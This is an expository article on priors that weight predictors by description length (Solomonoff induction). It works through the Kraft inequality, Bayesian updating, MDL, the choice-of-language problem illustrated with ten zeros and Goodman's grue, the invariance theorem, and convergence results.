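# Priors that weight predictors by description length, and what they predict when the data do not settle the answer

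## Predictors, description lengths and weights

A length-based prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any data arrive. Each hypothesis is a rule for making predictions. If the shortest computer program that generates a rule is L bits long, the rule gets the weight 2^(-L), so each extra bit halves its weight. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

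Such a prior matters most when several rules fit all the data so far but disagree about the question at hand, because their description lengths then determine the forecast.

### Predictors and programs

A predictor is a rule that takes the data so far, or an input, and returns a prediction or a probability for each possible outcome. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers data that form a growing string of zeros and ones. A predictor there takes any finite string and returns the probability that the next bit is 0 and the probability that it is 1. A deterministic predictor always gives one of the two outcomes probability 1. In machine learning, a predictor more often takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label, but the same arithmetic applies.

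A program is a finite string of bits that a machine can run. The description length of a predictor is the number of bits in the shortest program that generates it in a fixed language. Another language may give a different length.

The programs must form a prefix code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where a program ends without an end marker. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a way to turn arbitrary bit strings into such a code. Each string gets a preamble consisting of a run of ones, a zero, and the string's length. The number of ones equals the number of digits in the length. If the length is written in ordinary binary, a 100-bit string needs a 15-bit preamble: seven ones, a zero, and the seven digits 1100100.

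### The Kraft inequality

For any prefix code, the sum of 2^(-L) over all programs is at most 1, where L is a program's length in bits. This is the Kraft inequality. To prove it, suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and records the results as bits. The record begins with a particular program of L bits with probability 2^(-L). It cannot begin with two different programs, because one would then be the beginning of the other, which a prefix code does not allow. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

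Without the prefix condition, the sum would be infinite. There are 2^L strings of length L, each with weight 2^(-L), so every length would contribute a total of 1.

Lengths can serve as prior weights because the inequality keeps the sum of the weights finite. The weights are also positive, so dividing each by the sum gives proper probabilities. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a description language as any assignment of lengths to predictors that satisfies the inequality. If N predictors are treated equally, each has a length of log2 N bits. For a neural network, the length can be the number of bits needed to store its parameters. Conversely, any probability distribution over predictors gives valid lengths if each length is minus the base-2 logarithm of the predictor's probability, rounded up.

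At most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, because each has a weight of at least 2^(-k) and the weights cannot sum to more than 1. In any language, for example, at most 1,024 predictors can have descriptions of ten bits or fewer.

### How data change the weights

Bayes' rule turns prior weights into posterior ones. Multiply each predictor's weight by the probability that it gave to the data, then divide by the total:

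posterior weight of f = 2^(-L(f)) × P_f(data) / [sum over all predictors g of 2^(-L(g)) × P_g(data)]

*Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) does this in a single step. Doing it bit by bit, with the posterior after each bit as the prior for the next, gives the same result.

For a deterministic predictor, P_f(data) is either 1 or 0. One wrong prediction eliminates the predictor, and otherwise its weight changes only through division by the total. The predictors that remain are the surviving hypotheses. If two of them have lengths L1 and L2, the odds of the first against the second are 2^(-L1) / 2^(-L2) = 2^(L2-L1). These odds do not depend on the data, so they stay the same however much further data both predictors fit. A difference of one bit gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the shorter predictor, and a difference of ten bits gives 1,024 to 1.

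Log loss measures how well a probabilistic predictor fits the data. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a forecast of 1/8 has a loss of three. Losses add up over a sequence, so the probability a predictor gives to the data is 2^(-total log loss). The posterior weight is proportional to 2^(-L) times this probability, where L is the description length, and so to 2^(-(L + total log loss)). Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, express the trade-off in the same way, as the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model.

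Suppose "repeat 01" has a description length of 3 bits and "every bit is a fair coin toss" has one of 2. Before any data, the odds are 2 to 1 for the fair coin. The fair coin then loses one bit on every observation, while "repeat 01" loses nothing as long as the pattern holds. After 0101, the totals of description length and loss are 3 bits for the pattern and 6 for the coin, which gives odds of 8 to 1 for the pattern. After ten such bits, the totals are 3 and 12, and the odds are 512 to 1. A single break in the pattern would give "repeat 01" an infinite loss and leave all the weight on the fair coin.

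### A worked example

A small language could have four deterministic predictors with codewords 00, 010, 011000 and 011001, none of which is a prefix of another. The data are 0101.

| Predictor | Description length | Prior weight | Posterior after 0101 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all zeros | 2 | 16/64 | 0 | – |
| repeat 01 | 3 | 8/64 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 01 twice, then zeros | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0 |
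| 01 twice, then ones | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1 |

"All zeros" has the shortest description, so it starts with the most weight, 16 parts out of 26. The first bit, 0, leaves the weights unchanged because all four predictors predict it. The second bit, 1, eliminates "all zeros". The last two bits match all three remaining predictors, so their weights stay at 8, 1 and 1, which gives posteriors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

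The forecast for the fifth bit, called the mixture, is the average of the survivors' predictions, weighted by their current weights. Two survivors with a combined weight of 0.9 predict a 0, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.9.

Suppose the fifth bit is a 0. "01 twice, then ones" is ruled out, and the weights of the other two predictors rise to 8/9 and 1/9. Their odds are still 8 to 1, as they were before any data, because their lengths are still 3 and 6. Both predicted the fifth bit correctly, but they differ on the sixth. "Repeat 01" predicts a 1 and the other predicts a 0, so the mixture now gives a 1 the probability 8/9.

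If the fifth bit is a 1, the posterior changes more abruptly. Only "01 twice, then ones" is left, and its posterior rises from 0.1 to 1. The mixture's log loss on that bit is 3.3 bits. It would have been about 0.15 bits for a 0.

### The mixture and the shortest-fit rule

The shortest-fit rule, also called minimum description length (MDL) learning, uses the same lengths but forecasts with only the shortest predictor consistent with the data. For probabilistic predictors, it uses the one with the smallest sum of length and log loss. After 0101, it keeps "repeat 01" and predicts a 0 with certainty, whereas the mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.9. If the next bit is 1, the shortest-fit forecast has infinite log loss.

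*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the contrast to two maxims. Epicurus held that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham that one should discard all but the simplest. The mixture keeps every consistent theory, as Epicurus advised, but gives the simpler ones more weight, following Ockham's preference for simplicity.

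The two methods give nearly the same forecasts when one predictor is much shorter than its rivals, and differ more when many predictors have similar lengths. Poland and Hutter give an example with N sequences of equal weight. The true sequence is all ones. Each of the other N−1 switches permanently from ones to zeros at a different one of the first N−1 positions. At each of these positions, only one sequence that still fits the data predicts an immediate switch, so the mixture gives the switch a small probability, starting at 1/N. Poland and Hutter compare the mixture with a variant of MDL that finds, for each possible next bit, the best single predictor that fits the data plus that bit. Through the first N−1 steps, each bit has such a predictor and their weights are equal, so the variant gives each bit probability 1/2. With N = 1,024, the variant's squared errors add up to about 511, while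 the mixture's add up to at most 6.9.

The plain shortest-fit rule's performance here depends entirely on how it breaks ties. If it always picks the sequence that switches soonest, it is wrong 1,023 times in a row, and if it picks the sequence of endless ones, it is never wrong. In general, when the true predictor has length L, the mixture's total squared error is at most L × ln 2, while the corresponding bounds for MDL grow like 2^L. The shortest-fit rule is still more common in practice because working with one model takes less computation than working with all of them. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a complexity penalty is roughly a search of this type.

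### One program or all of them

Length-based priors go back to Ray Solomonoff, whose *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) proposed assigning probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them. A universal machine can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable translator. The paper offered four such models but, by its own account, few rigorous results. Leonid Levin gave a rigorous version in the early 1970s. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that a single universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. The length-based prior over all programs of a universal machine is now called the Solomonoff prior, and no algorithm can compute it exactly.

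Many programs can generate the same predictor. A prior can count only the shortest, as the definition of description length does, or add up 2^(-length) over all of them. This sum is the probability that random coin tosses produce some program for the predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a third method, giving a predictor the sum of the weights of all the numbers that index it in a list.

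Whether a predictor's weight comes from its shortest program alone or from all its programs can change which predictor ranks higher. Suppose predictor A has one program, of 6 bits, and predictor B has eight, each of 8 bits. Counting only the shortest program puts A ahead by 4 to 1. Adding up all the programs gives A a weight of 1/64 and B a weight of 8/256, so B leads by 2 to 1. For small languages, one can compute both weights. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this for its benchmark, with a cap on program length, and its software records each behaviour's total weight alongside its shortest description.

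For programs that print a fixed string and halt, the total weight of all the programs for a string equals the weight of the shortest one, up to a constant factor that is the same for every string. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitányi, 2007) cites this result as Levin's coding theorem of 1974.

A program k bits longer than the shortest has 2^(-k) times its weight, but the combined weight of all such programs can fall off more slowly. A theorem in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that the combined weight also falls off as 2^(-k), up to a constant. The counting bound in the proof does not establish this, because it allows about 2^k programs of that length, which together would weigh as much as the shortest one. For example, if a language allows comments that the machine skips, a program can carry any of 2^n comments of n bits. With the preamble described earlier, each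 comment adds about n + 2 log2 n bits, so the combined weight of the commented programs shrinks only about as fast as 1/n^2.

The coding theorem may not extend to predictors. Its proof relies on an algorithm that runs all programs side by side and records which ones print a given string. No algorithm can determine in general whether two programs agree on every input, so Lang expects no similar theorem to hold for the total weight of a predictor. If so, the two priors over predictors are different, although their mixtures give every sequence the same probability up to a constant factor.

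### Three ways in which data can fail to settle a question

Underdetermination occurs when the surviving hypotheses give different answers to the question being asked. It has three sources, and the effect of more data depends on the source.

There may be too few data so far, as is the case after 0101. The surviving predictors disagree about bits still to come, and in the four-predictor language two more bits are always enough to leave a single survivor. Until those bits arrive, the forecast depends on the predictors' description lengths.

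The data may also never include the cases on which the hypotheses differ. Suppose that the source in the example restarts after every four bits, so that an observer sees 0101 again and again. Even a million runs leave the odds at 8 to 1 to 1, because the source always restarts before the fifth bit, which would settle the matter. Ordinary guarantees for learning from examples don't cover unseen cases of this kind either. Yang and colleagues prove one such guarantee for the shortest-fit rule when the examples come independently from a fixed distribution. With probability at least 1−δ, the error rate of the chosen predictor is at most (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, where L is its length and n is the number of examples. For a predictor of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.7 percent. It applies only to new inputs from the same distribution. As Yang and colleagues note, two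 predictors can both fit the examples and have comparable guarantees, yet disagree on other inputs.

Finally, the hypotheses may agree on every possible observation. Lang gives an example in the discussion below the post, in which a third machine reads a random bit and then behaves like machine A or machine B, depending on the bit. A prior that gives each of the three machines a third of the weight yields the same probability for every sequence as a prior that gives half to A and half to B, so no data could favour one prior over the other. Rathmanner and Hutter would see little harm in that, since they hold that only a model's predictions matter for practical purposes.

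That answer works only when the question is about something observable. Two programs may make the same predictions about every observation but attach different values to a quantity that no observation reveals. The odds between them then stay at 2^(L2-L1), whatever is observed.

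## The next bit after ten zeros

Suppose an observer has seen the bits 0000000000 and has to predict the next one. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) uses this case to ask whether a prior based on description length supports the common-sense prediction of another zero.

Two of the many predictors that fit the ten bits are "always 0" and "ten 0s, then 1s". Neth writes a toy program for each in Python. The program for "always 0" needs only a loop that prints 0 forever. The program for "ten 0s, then 1s" also needs a counter, a test of the counter's value and a second print command.

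Suppose the shortest programs for these predictors are 5 and 12 bits long in a universal language called Plain. Both predictors gave the ten zeros a probability of 1, so the data don't change their prior odds, which are 2^(12-5), or 128 to 1, in favor of "always 0". If no other predictors had survived, the mixture would give another zero a probability of 128/129, or about 0.992.

In a universal language, infinitely many other predictors also fit the ten zeros, such as "ten 0s, one 1, then 0s". Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that after n identical bits, the full mixture under the Solomonoff prior gives a different next bit probability 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. A program that breaks the run after n bits has to encode n, and most large numbers take many bits to encode.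 The probability of a break is higher at large numbers that have a short description. In Hutter's sunrise example, the mixture gives doomsday a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a day with a typical number of about the same size. The constant factor depends on the language, so the formula gives no figure for n = 10.

### A language with the lengths swapped

A second universal language, Flip, runs the same programs as Plain but inverts every output bit from the eleventh onward. A program that prints endless zeros in Plain therefore prints ten zeros and then endless ones in Flip, and vice versa, so the two predictors swap description lengths.

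| | Plain | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "always 0" | 5 | 12 |
| Length of "ten 0s, then 1s" | 12 | 5 |
| Odds of a 0 against a 1 | 128 to 1 | 1 to 128 |
| Probability that the next bit is 0 | 0.992 | 0.008 |

Flip is as universal as Plain. For any machine V, there is a modified machine that produces V's output with every bit from the eleventh onward inverted. Plain can run the modified machine's programs with a translator. With the same translator, Flip runs V's programs, because it inverts those bits again and so restores V's output.

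The reversal holds for the full mixture of programs, not just for two predictors. Every program that continues the ten zeros with a 0 in Plain continues them with a 1 in Flip, and vice versa, so Flip's mixture gives a 1 the same probability that Plain's gives a 0. Each program's first ten bits are the same in both languages, so both languages give the observed data the same probability, and the data do not favor either one.

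### Green and grue

Neth calls machines like Plain's "natural" and machines like Flip's "gruesome", after the "new riddle of induction" that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is green and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they predict different colors for the next emerald.

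Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on which predicates one takes as primitive. If green and blue are primitive, the definition of grue has to mention observation and the definition of green does not. Goodman paired grue with "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would need a longer phrase of the same form to define green: grue and already observed, or bleen and not yet observed.

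Flip is a version of this problem for programs. If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, ten zeros record ten green emeralds. "All emeralds are green" is then "always 0", and "all emeralds are grue" is "ten 0s, then 1s". Someone who writes 0 for grue and 1 for bleen also records ten zeros, but in that notation "always 0" means that the next emerald is blue. Flip has short programs for the patterns that look regular in that notation. Neth concludes that without a principled reason to prefer natural machines, a length-based prior gives no reason to expect the next bit to be zero.

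### The invariance theorem

The standard defense of description length begins with a theorem about how far two languages can disagree. For any two universal languages 1 and 2, there are constants c1 and c2 such that every predictor f satisfies

L1(f) ≤ L2(f) + c1 and L2(f) ≤ L1(f) + c2,

where L1 and L2 are description lengths in the two languages. The constant c1 is the length of the shortest translator that lets machine 1 run the programs of machine 2, and c2 is the length of the shortest translator in the other direction.

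To prove this, let p be the shortest program for f in language 2. Machine 1 is universal, so some translator t, of length c1, makes it run whatever follows as a program in language 2. Then t followed by p is a program for f in language 1, with length c1 + L2(f). The shortest program for f in language 1 cannot be longer than that. Exchanging the languages gives the other inequality. Neither translator depends on f, so the same constants hold for every predictor.

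In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller proves the inequality for any two computers where one can emulate the other. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff had already indicated the result in 1964, before Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same notion of complexity.

The rule "invert every bit from the eleventh onward" translates between Plain and Flip in both directions, because applying it twice restores the original. "Ten 0s, then 1s" takes 5 bits in Flip, so if the translator takes c bits, it can take at most 5 + c bits in Plain. It takes 12 bits there, so c must be at least 7.

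### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how much each length can change between languages, but a forecast depends on the differences between lengths. Suppose f is shorter than g by d bits in language 1. In language 2, f may be up to c2 bits longer than before and g up to c1 bits shorter, so f's lead can fall to d − (c1 + c2). It can rise to d + (c1 + c2) if the changes go the other way. Changing languages can therefore shift the odds between f and g by a factor of up to 2^(c1+c2) in either direction.

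"Always 0" leads by 7 bits in Plain. The theorem guarantees that another language will also favor it, but only if the two translators total fewer than 7 bits. If each is 100 bits long, the theorem allows anything from odds of 2^207 to 1 for "always 0" to 2^193 to 1 against it.

Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the study of description length, often use the theorem to justify fixing any universal machine and defining everything relative to it. *Law without law* (2017) does this on the ground that the results do not depend too much on the choice. That is reasonable for long strings, since a constant of 200 bits matters little when the string is a million bits long. But Müller points out that work in artificial intelligence and physics often involves short strings, and Hutter accepts that forecasts for sequences shorter than a typical compiler can be arbitrary.

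The constants also have no upper limit if one may choose the language after seeing the data. Müller's example starts from an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million coin tosses. With high probability no short program prints the string, so the machine gives it a probability of about 2^(-1,000,000). A second machine prints the string when it reads the one-bit program 0, and when a program begins with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is also universal, and it gives the string a probability above 1/2. It needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

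The same trick works on ten zeros. Let the program 0 print "ten 0s, then 1s", and let a program that begins with k ones run its remaining bits in Plain. "Always 0" now takes k + 5 bits and "ten 0s, then 1s" takes one, so the odds in favor of a 1 are 2^(k+4) to 1. The odds are 32 to 1 with k = 1 and 2^100 to 1 with k = 96.

Sterkenburg explains that the order of choice matters. If one fixes two languages first, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, but if one fixes the sequence first, the difference "can be literally anything", depending on the languages chosen. Defenders of the Solomonoff prior also reply that forecasts in different languages converge as data accumulate, but Neth observes that this does not help in the short run, which includes the eleventh bit.

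### Choosing a natural machine

Rathmanner and Hutter regard rigged languages as a philosophical nuisance. A language can make a long random string look simple by giving it a one-letter name, but a compiler from that language to ordinary machine code must still contain the whole string. They would therefore measure description length on a natural machine, one that does not make intuitively complex strings appear simple.

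They propose a more exact definition, in which a machine is natural if a short compiler for it exists on some agreed reference machine. They also adopt what Hutter calls the short compiler assumption, which says that any natural system can interpret the programs of any other with a single short program. They concede that the definition is circular, since the agreed reference machine should itself be natural, but they think this does little practical harm because any two natural machines will give nearly the same lengths.

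The criterion excludes Müller's rigged machine, whose compiler is about a million bits long, but it does not exclude Flip. The compiler between Plain and Flip is a one-line rule, which is short by any ordinary standard. It is also the same length in both directions, so the criterion does not determine which language is the natural one. To protect a lead of 7 bits, "short" would have to mean about three bits in each direction, and hardly any two distinct programming languages would meet that standard.

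We could also choose the smallest machine. This limits cheating, because a small machine can't contain a million random bits. If Plain can describe a machine in m bits, that description serves as a translator, so no predictor can be more than m bits shorter on that machine than in Plain.

But a small machine can be extreme, because it can require very long programs for other predictors. One example is the machine that reserves the program 0 for "ten 0s, then 1s" and requires k ones before any other program, with k set to 1,000. Its description in Plain contains little more than the number 1,000 and a program for "ten 0s, then 1s", yet it gives odds of 2^1004 to 1 that the next bit is a 1. A rule about size therefore has to require short translators in both directions, as the short compiler assumption does.

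Whether Plain's machine is smaller than Flip's depends on the language used to describe them. Flip's seems larger because it needs a counter that Plain's lacks, but someone who describes machines in Flip's terms starts with Flip's machine and has to add a counter to get Plain's, just as a speaker of grue and bleen has to add a clause to get green. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that it may be easier to agree on a natural way to encode machines as strings than on a natural machine, but they admit that the core problem remains.

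### Conditioning on everything already known

Real forecasters rarely have only ten bits of data. Rathmanner and Hutter propose including all earlier knowledge, up to the whole of science, and describe two ways to do it. One is to put the knowledge y at the front of the data and predict how the combined string continues. The other is to give y to the machine as an extra input, so that the length of a predictor becomes the length of the shortest program that generates it using y. They recommend the first for earlier observations and the second for a partial theory that one already trusts, and they expect nearly the same results from both. They argue that putting the knowledge at the front makes the string long enough that the choice of machine hardly affects the forecast.

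Hutter adds that extra knowledge y never misleads, because a program can ignore it, so no predictor's description grows by more than a constant. This limits how much y can loosen the bound on the mixture's total error, which depends on the length of the true predictor, but y can still worsen the prediction of a particular bit. Suppose y contains a program that counts to ten, which shortens "ten 0s, then 1s" from 12 bits to 6 and leaves "always 0" at 5. The odds for another zero then drop from 128:1 to 2:1, even if the next bit is a zero.

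Prior knowledge does limit the effect of a language fixed in advance. If y comes first and has a trillion bits, Flip starts inverting at the eleventh bit, long before the ten zeros, and a regular pattern is still regular after inversion. The difficulty returns with a language that inverts every bit after the end of y and the ten zeros. This language matches Plain on all of science and the ten zeros, but it gives a 1 as the next bit exactly the probability that Plain gives a 0. Writing down the position of its switch takes about 40 bits, because 2^40 is roughly a trillion. Needing those bits to describe a change at that position lowers the probability of a 1 in Plain and of a 0 in the other language.

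Goodman's riddle has the same structure, because "grue" switches from green to blue at the point where people's observations end, however much they have observed. Hutter claims only that forecasts from long strings depend less on which "reasonable" machine is chosen. Conditioning on knowledge therefore reduces the problem for natural languages, but excluding unnatural ones requires another argument.

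### Averaging over machines

Müller tries to avoid choosing a single computer by looking for a probability distribution over all universal computers, so that a string's probability could be its average over them. He starts from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one by reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate the rigged one.

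To turn this into a distribution, Müller defines a random walk from computer to computer. After reading one bit, a universal computer treats the remaining input as some other computer would. For at least one of the two possible bits, that other computer is also universal, and the walk moves to it. If both bits lead to universal computers, the walk moves to either with equal probability. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning probabilities that further steps leave unchanged, computers that are easy to imitate would get high probabilities and rigged ones low probabilities.

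Müller proves that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. He constructs a sequence of universal computers M1, M2, M3, …, in which Mi starts by reading i bits. If all i bits are zeros, it continues as an ordinary universal computer, and otherwise it continues as M(i+1). The chance of leaving the sequence at step i is 2^(-i), so a walk that starts at M1 stays in the sequence forever, never returning to M1, with a probability of at least 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.289. If the walk had a stationary distribution, it would be certain to return to M1 eventually.

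Some smaller sets of computers do have stationary distributions. In Müller's example, every computer in the set resets to one chosen universal computer whenever a chosen word appears in the input, so the average depends on the chosen word and computer. Müller also proves that no set can be the unique right one. If a computable rule renames output strings one for one, applying it to the output of every computer in a set with a stationary distribution gives another such set, in which each renamed string has the original string's probability.

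Inverting every bit from the eleventh onward is a renaming of this kind. It exchanges the string of eleven zeros with the string of ten zeros and a one. If applying it changes the set of computers, there are two equally good averages, with the probabilities of those two strings swapped. If it leaves the set unchanged, another of Müller's theorems implies that the two strings are equally probable. The method does not favor a zero over a one as the next bit in either case.

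Müller goes further and argues, without proving it, that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. Strings stand for things in the world, and someone has to choose how to encode those things. One physicist may encode the state of a gas with the positions of the particles first and another with the velocities first, and a computable renaming connects the two encodings. Any measure of complexity for strings therefore gives different values for the same gas under different encodings. Neth notes in passing that forecasts depend on how one turns a real problem into bits as well as on the machine.

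Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts a prior over universal machines, giving each machine U a positive weight H(U). The probability of a string is the sum over all machines of H(U) times the probability that U assigns to the string. Young calls H the hyperprior, a prior over priors.

Young proves that the priors obtainable by averaging with a hyperprior are exactly the Solomonoff priors of single universal machines, so averaging produces no new ones. Every such average is a Solomonoff prior because a mixture of mixtures is again a mixture. To prove the converse, Young takes an arbitrary Solomonoff prior and puts almost all of the hyperprior's weight on a slightly adjusted version of it, with the adjustment chosen to cancel the effect of all the other machines. Since unrestricted weights can produce every Solomonoff prior, including Flip's, a theory of natural machines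 has to rule out some weights. Young states that the method depends on the choice of hyperprior just as the original method depends on the choice of machine.

With only the two predictors, the hyperprior over Plain and Flip directly determines the forecast. Plain has weight h and Flip has weight 1 − h. Both languages give the ten zeros the same probability, so observing them does not change h. The probability of another zero is h × 128/129 + (1 − h) × 1/129, which is 0.894 when h = 0.9 and exactly 1/2 when the weights are equal.

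The hyperprior adds a way to learn from other sequences. Suppose the weights are equal and an earlier sequence from the same source ran to eleven zeros. Plain gave the eleventh zero a probability of 128/129 and Flip gave it 1/129, so the odds between the languages become 128 to 1 in favor of Plain. When the next sequence reaches ten zeros, the probability of another is 0.985. If every sequence stops at ten bits, the weights stay equal and the probability of another zero stays at 1/2.

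### Treating the language as knowledge

Solomonoff came to accept the dependence on the language. *Algorithmic Probability: Theory and Applications* (Solomonoff, 2009) describes subjectivity as the personal experience that a statistician must put into the system, and calls it a desirable feature rather than a "Bug". On this view, a person who uses Plain in effect believes, before seeing any data, that "always 0" is 128 times as probable as "ten 0s, then 1s". Someone who knows that the device switches its output after every ten bits would do well to use a language in which such switches have short programs.

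Existing knowledge can be built into the machine. If a machine takes y as an extra input, then the same machine with y built in is also a universal machine, and its description lengths reflect what y contains. Hutter describes a similar way to get a personal prior, which is to start from an objective prior and update it on a written record of all past experience. This still requires a language for the objective prior, and description lengths in that language do not reflect anyone's experience.

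A universal language also fixes the description length of every predictor. A statistician who chooses a language for its prediction after ten zeros therefore also accepts its predictions after every other sequence, and no algorithm can compute them all.

Sterkenburg concludes more generally that every computable learning method has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that help it on some data and hurt it on other data. He sees arguments for one universal machine over another as arguments for a particular bias, and would rather researchers examine that bias directly than appeal to a universal standard of simplicity. For the ten zeros, this means asking what is known about the source of the bits. If the eleventh bit is a 0, a forecaster who considered only the two predictors has a log loss of 0.01 bits using Plain and 7.01 bits using Flip. If it is a 1, the losses are reversed.

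## Two forecasters watching the same endless sequence

Suppose one forecaster uses Plain, another uses Flip, and the sequence of bits never ends. After ten zeros, the Plain forecaster gives a probability of 0.992 that the next bit is zero, and the Flip forecaster gives 0.008. Defenders of the Solomonoff prior expect such forecasters to agree eventually. Several theorems support this expectation, but only under certain conditions.

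### A bound on total loss

Regret is the extra log loss that one forecaster accumulates compared with another. If a mixture gives predictor f prior weight w, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence exceeds f's by at most −log2(w) bits.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof. The probability that the mixture assigns to the data is a sum over all predictors. One term of the sum is w × P_f(data), and no term is negative, so

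P_mix(data) ≥ w × P_f(data).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log2 P_mix(data) ≤ −log2 P_f(data) − log2(w).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is f's. The proof assumes nothing about the source of the data, so the bound holds for every sequence.

Suppose the zeros never stop. If the mixture contains only "always 0" and "ten 0s, then 1s", Flip gives "always 0" a weight of 1/129, so the bound on total loss is 7.01 bits. The forecaster who uses Flip loses exactly that much on the eleventh bit and nothing afterward. With all programs included, "always 0" has a weight of at least 2^(-5) in Plain and 2^(-12) in Flip, so the total loss is at most 5 bits with Plain and 12 bits with Flip.

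If the translator between the two forecasters' languages takes c bits, each forecaster's mixture gives any data at least 2^(-c) times the probability that the other's gives. Their total losses therefore differ by at most c bits on any sequence.

### When the errors can come

Suppose a predictor with weight 2^(-20) is always right. Its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times. By the same calculation, it can give the true bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times.

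The bound does not limit when these errors occur. Predictors with half of the remaining weight could fail at position 10, predictors with half of what is then left at position 100, and so on up to position 10^20. The mixture would lose one bit at each of these 20 positions and nothing in between. Or all the rivals could fail together at the millionth bit, and the mixture would lose all 20 bits there after forecasting every earlier bit perfectly.

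Hutter derives a bound on future errors given the data seen so far. After n observations, the expected total error still to come is at most about (K(source given the data) + K(n)) × ln 2, up to a constant. Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes an object, so the first term counts only the information about the source that is missing from the data. In Hutter's example, a source shows the same picture repeatedly, and describing the picture takes about a million bits. The ordinary bound allows for errors on the order of a million. Once the picture has appeared, the bound on future errors is a small constant, because the source is easy to describe given the picture.

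K(n) also appears in Hutter's estimate that the probability of a 1 after n zeros is roughly 2^(-K(n)). To prove the lower bound, we can turn any program that begins by printing n zeros into one that prints n zeros and then a 1. We do this by putting a fixed routine and the shortest program for n in front of it. The routine runs the original program until it has printed n zeros, then prints a 1 and halts. This adds K(n) bits plus a constant to every program, so the programs that print n zeros and then a 1 have at least about 2^(-K(n)) of the total weight of those that print n zeros.

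For the upper limit, Hutter uses the fact that the first 1 can appear in only one place. The mixture's probabilities for "n zeros, then a 1", summed over all n, therefore total at most 1, so they define a code for the numbers n. An algorithm can approximate these probabilities from below, and the codewords of such a code can be shorter than the shortest programs for the same numbers by at most a constant.

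A switch at a simple n therefore remains comparatively likely. Most numbers near a million take about 20 bits or more to specify. If the program for 2^20 = 1,048,576 took only 10 bits, a switch there would be about a thousand times as likely as one at a nearby number that takes 20 bits.

These spikes have a finite total, because on endless zeros the probabilities that Plain's mixture gives to a 1 add up to at most 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5. Laplace's rule, a standard formula, gives a 1 the probability (k+1)/(n+2) after n bits that include k ones. After n zeros, this is 1/(n+2), and these terms have an infinite sum. After ten zeros, the rule gives a thousand more zeros a probability of only 11/1011, or about 0.011, and it gives endless zeros a probability of zero no matter how many have appeared. The Solomonoff prior gives "always 0" a positive weight from the start, so the probability it gives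 to endless further zeros can approach 1 as zeros accumulate.

Hutter admits that extra caution on day 2^20 looks odd, but defends it with cases where something does happen at a special number, such as the software faults people expected on January 1, 2000. A forecaster who does not know when the sequence began must also average over possible starting points, which smooths out the spikes.

### The convergence theorem

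David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the main convergence theorem in 1962. The theorem assumes that every event with positive probability under the source generating the sequence also has positive probability under the forecaster's prior. Then, with probability 1 under the source, the largest difference between the source's probability and the forecaster's probability for any event tends to zero as data accumulate. This includes events about the next bit, the number of ones among the next hundred bits, and the whole future, such as "no further 1 will appear".

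A mixture meets the condition for every source it gives a positive weight w, because it assigns each event at least w times the probability that the source does. If two forecasters use mixtures that both include the source generating the sequence, their forecasts approach that source's probabilities and therefore each other. For example, if the source is a coin that shows a 1 two thirds of the time, both forecasters' probabilities for a 1 tend to 2/3.

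Neth applies the theorem to two Solomonoff priors, after rescaling them into ordinary probability distributions. Each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it, so each forecaster is certain in advance that their predictions will converge.

The theorem requires the source to be among the hypotheses, which for Solomonoff priors normally means that it is computable. Some uncomputable sources can still be learned. If a coin's probability of showing a 1 is uncomputable, Laplace's rule still learns it, with an expected regret that grows only like half of log2 n, or about 10 bits after a million tosses. Hutter points out that the Solomonoff mixture does at least as well as any such computable rule, up to a constant.

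The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. It assumes that the forecasts do not affect the data, which is false for an agent whose actions determine what it observes.

### Sequences on which the forecasts never settle

"With probability 1" allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff forecasters there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

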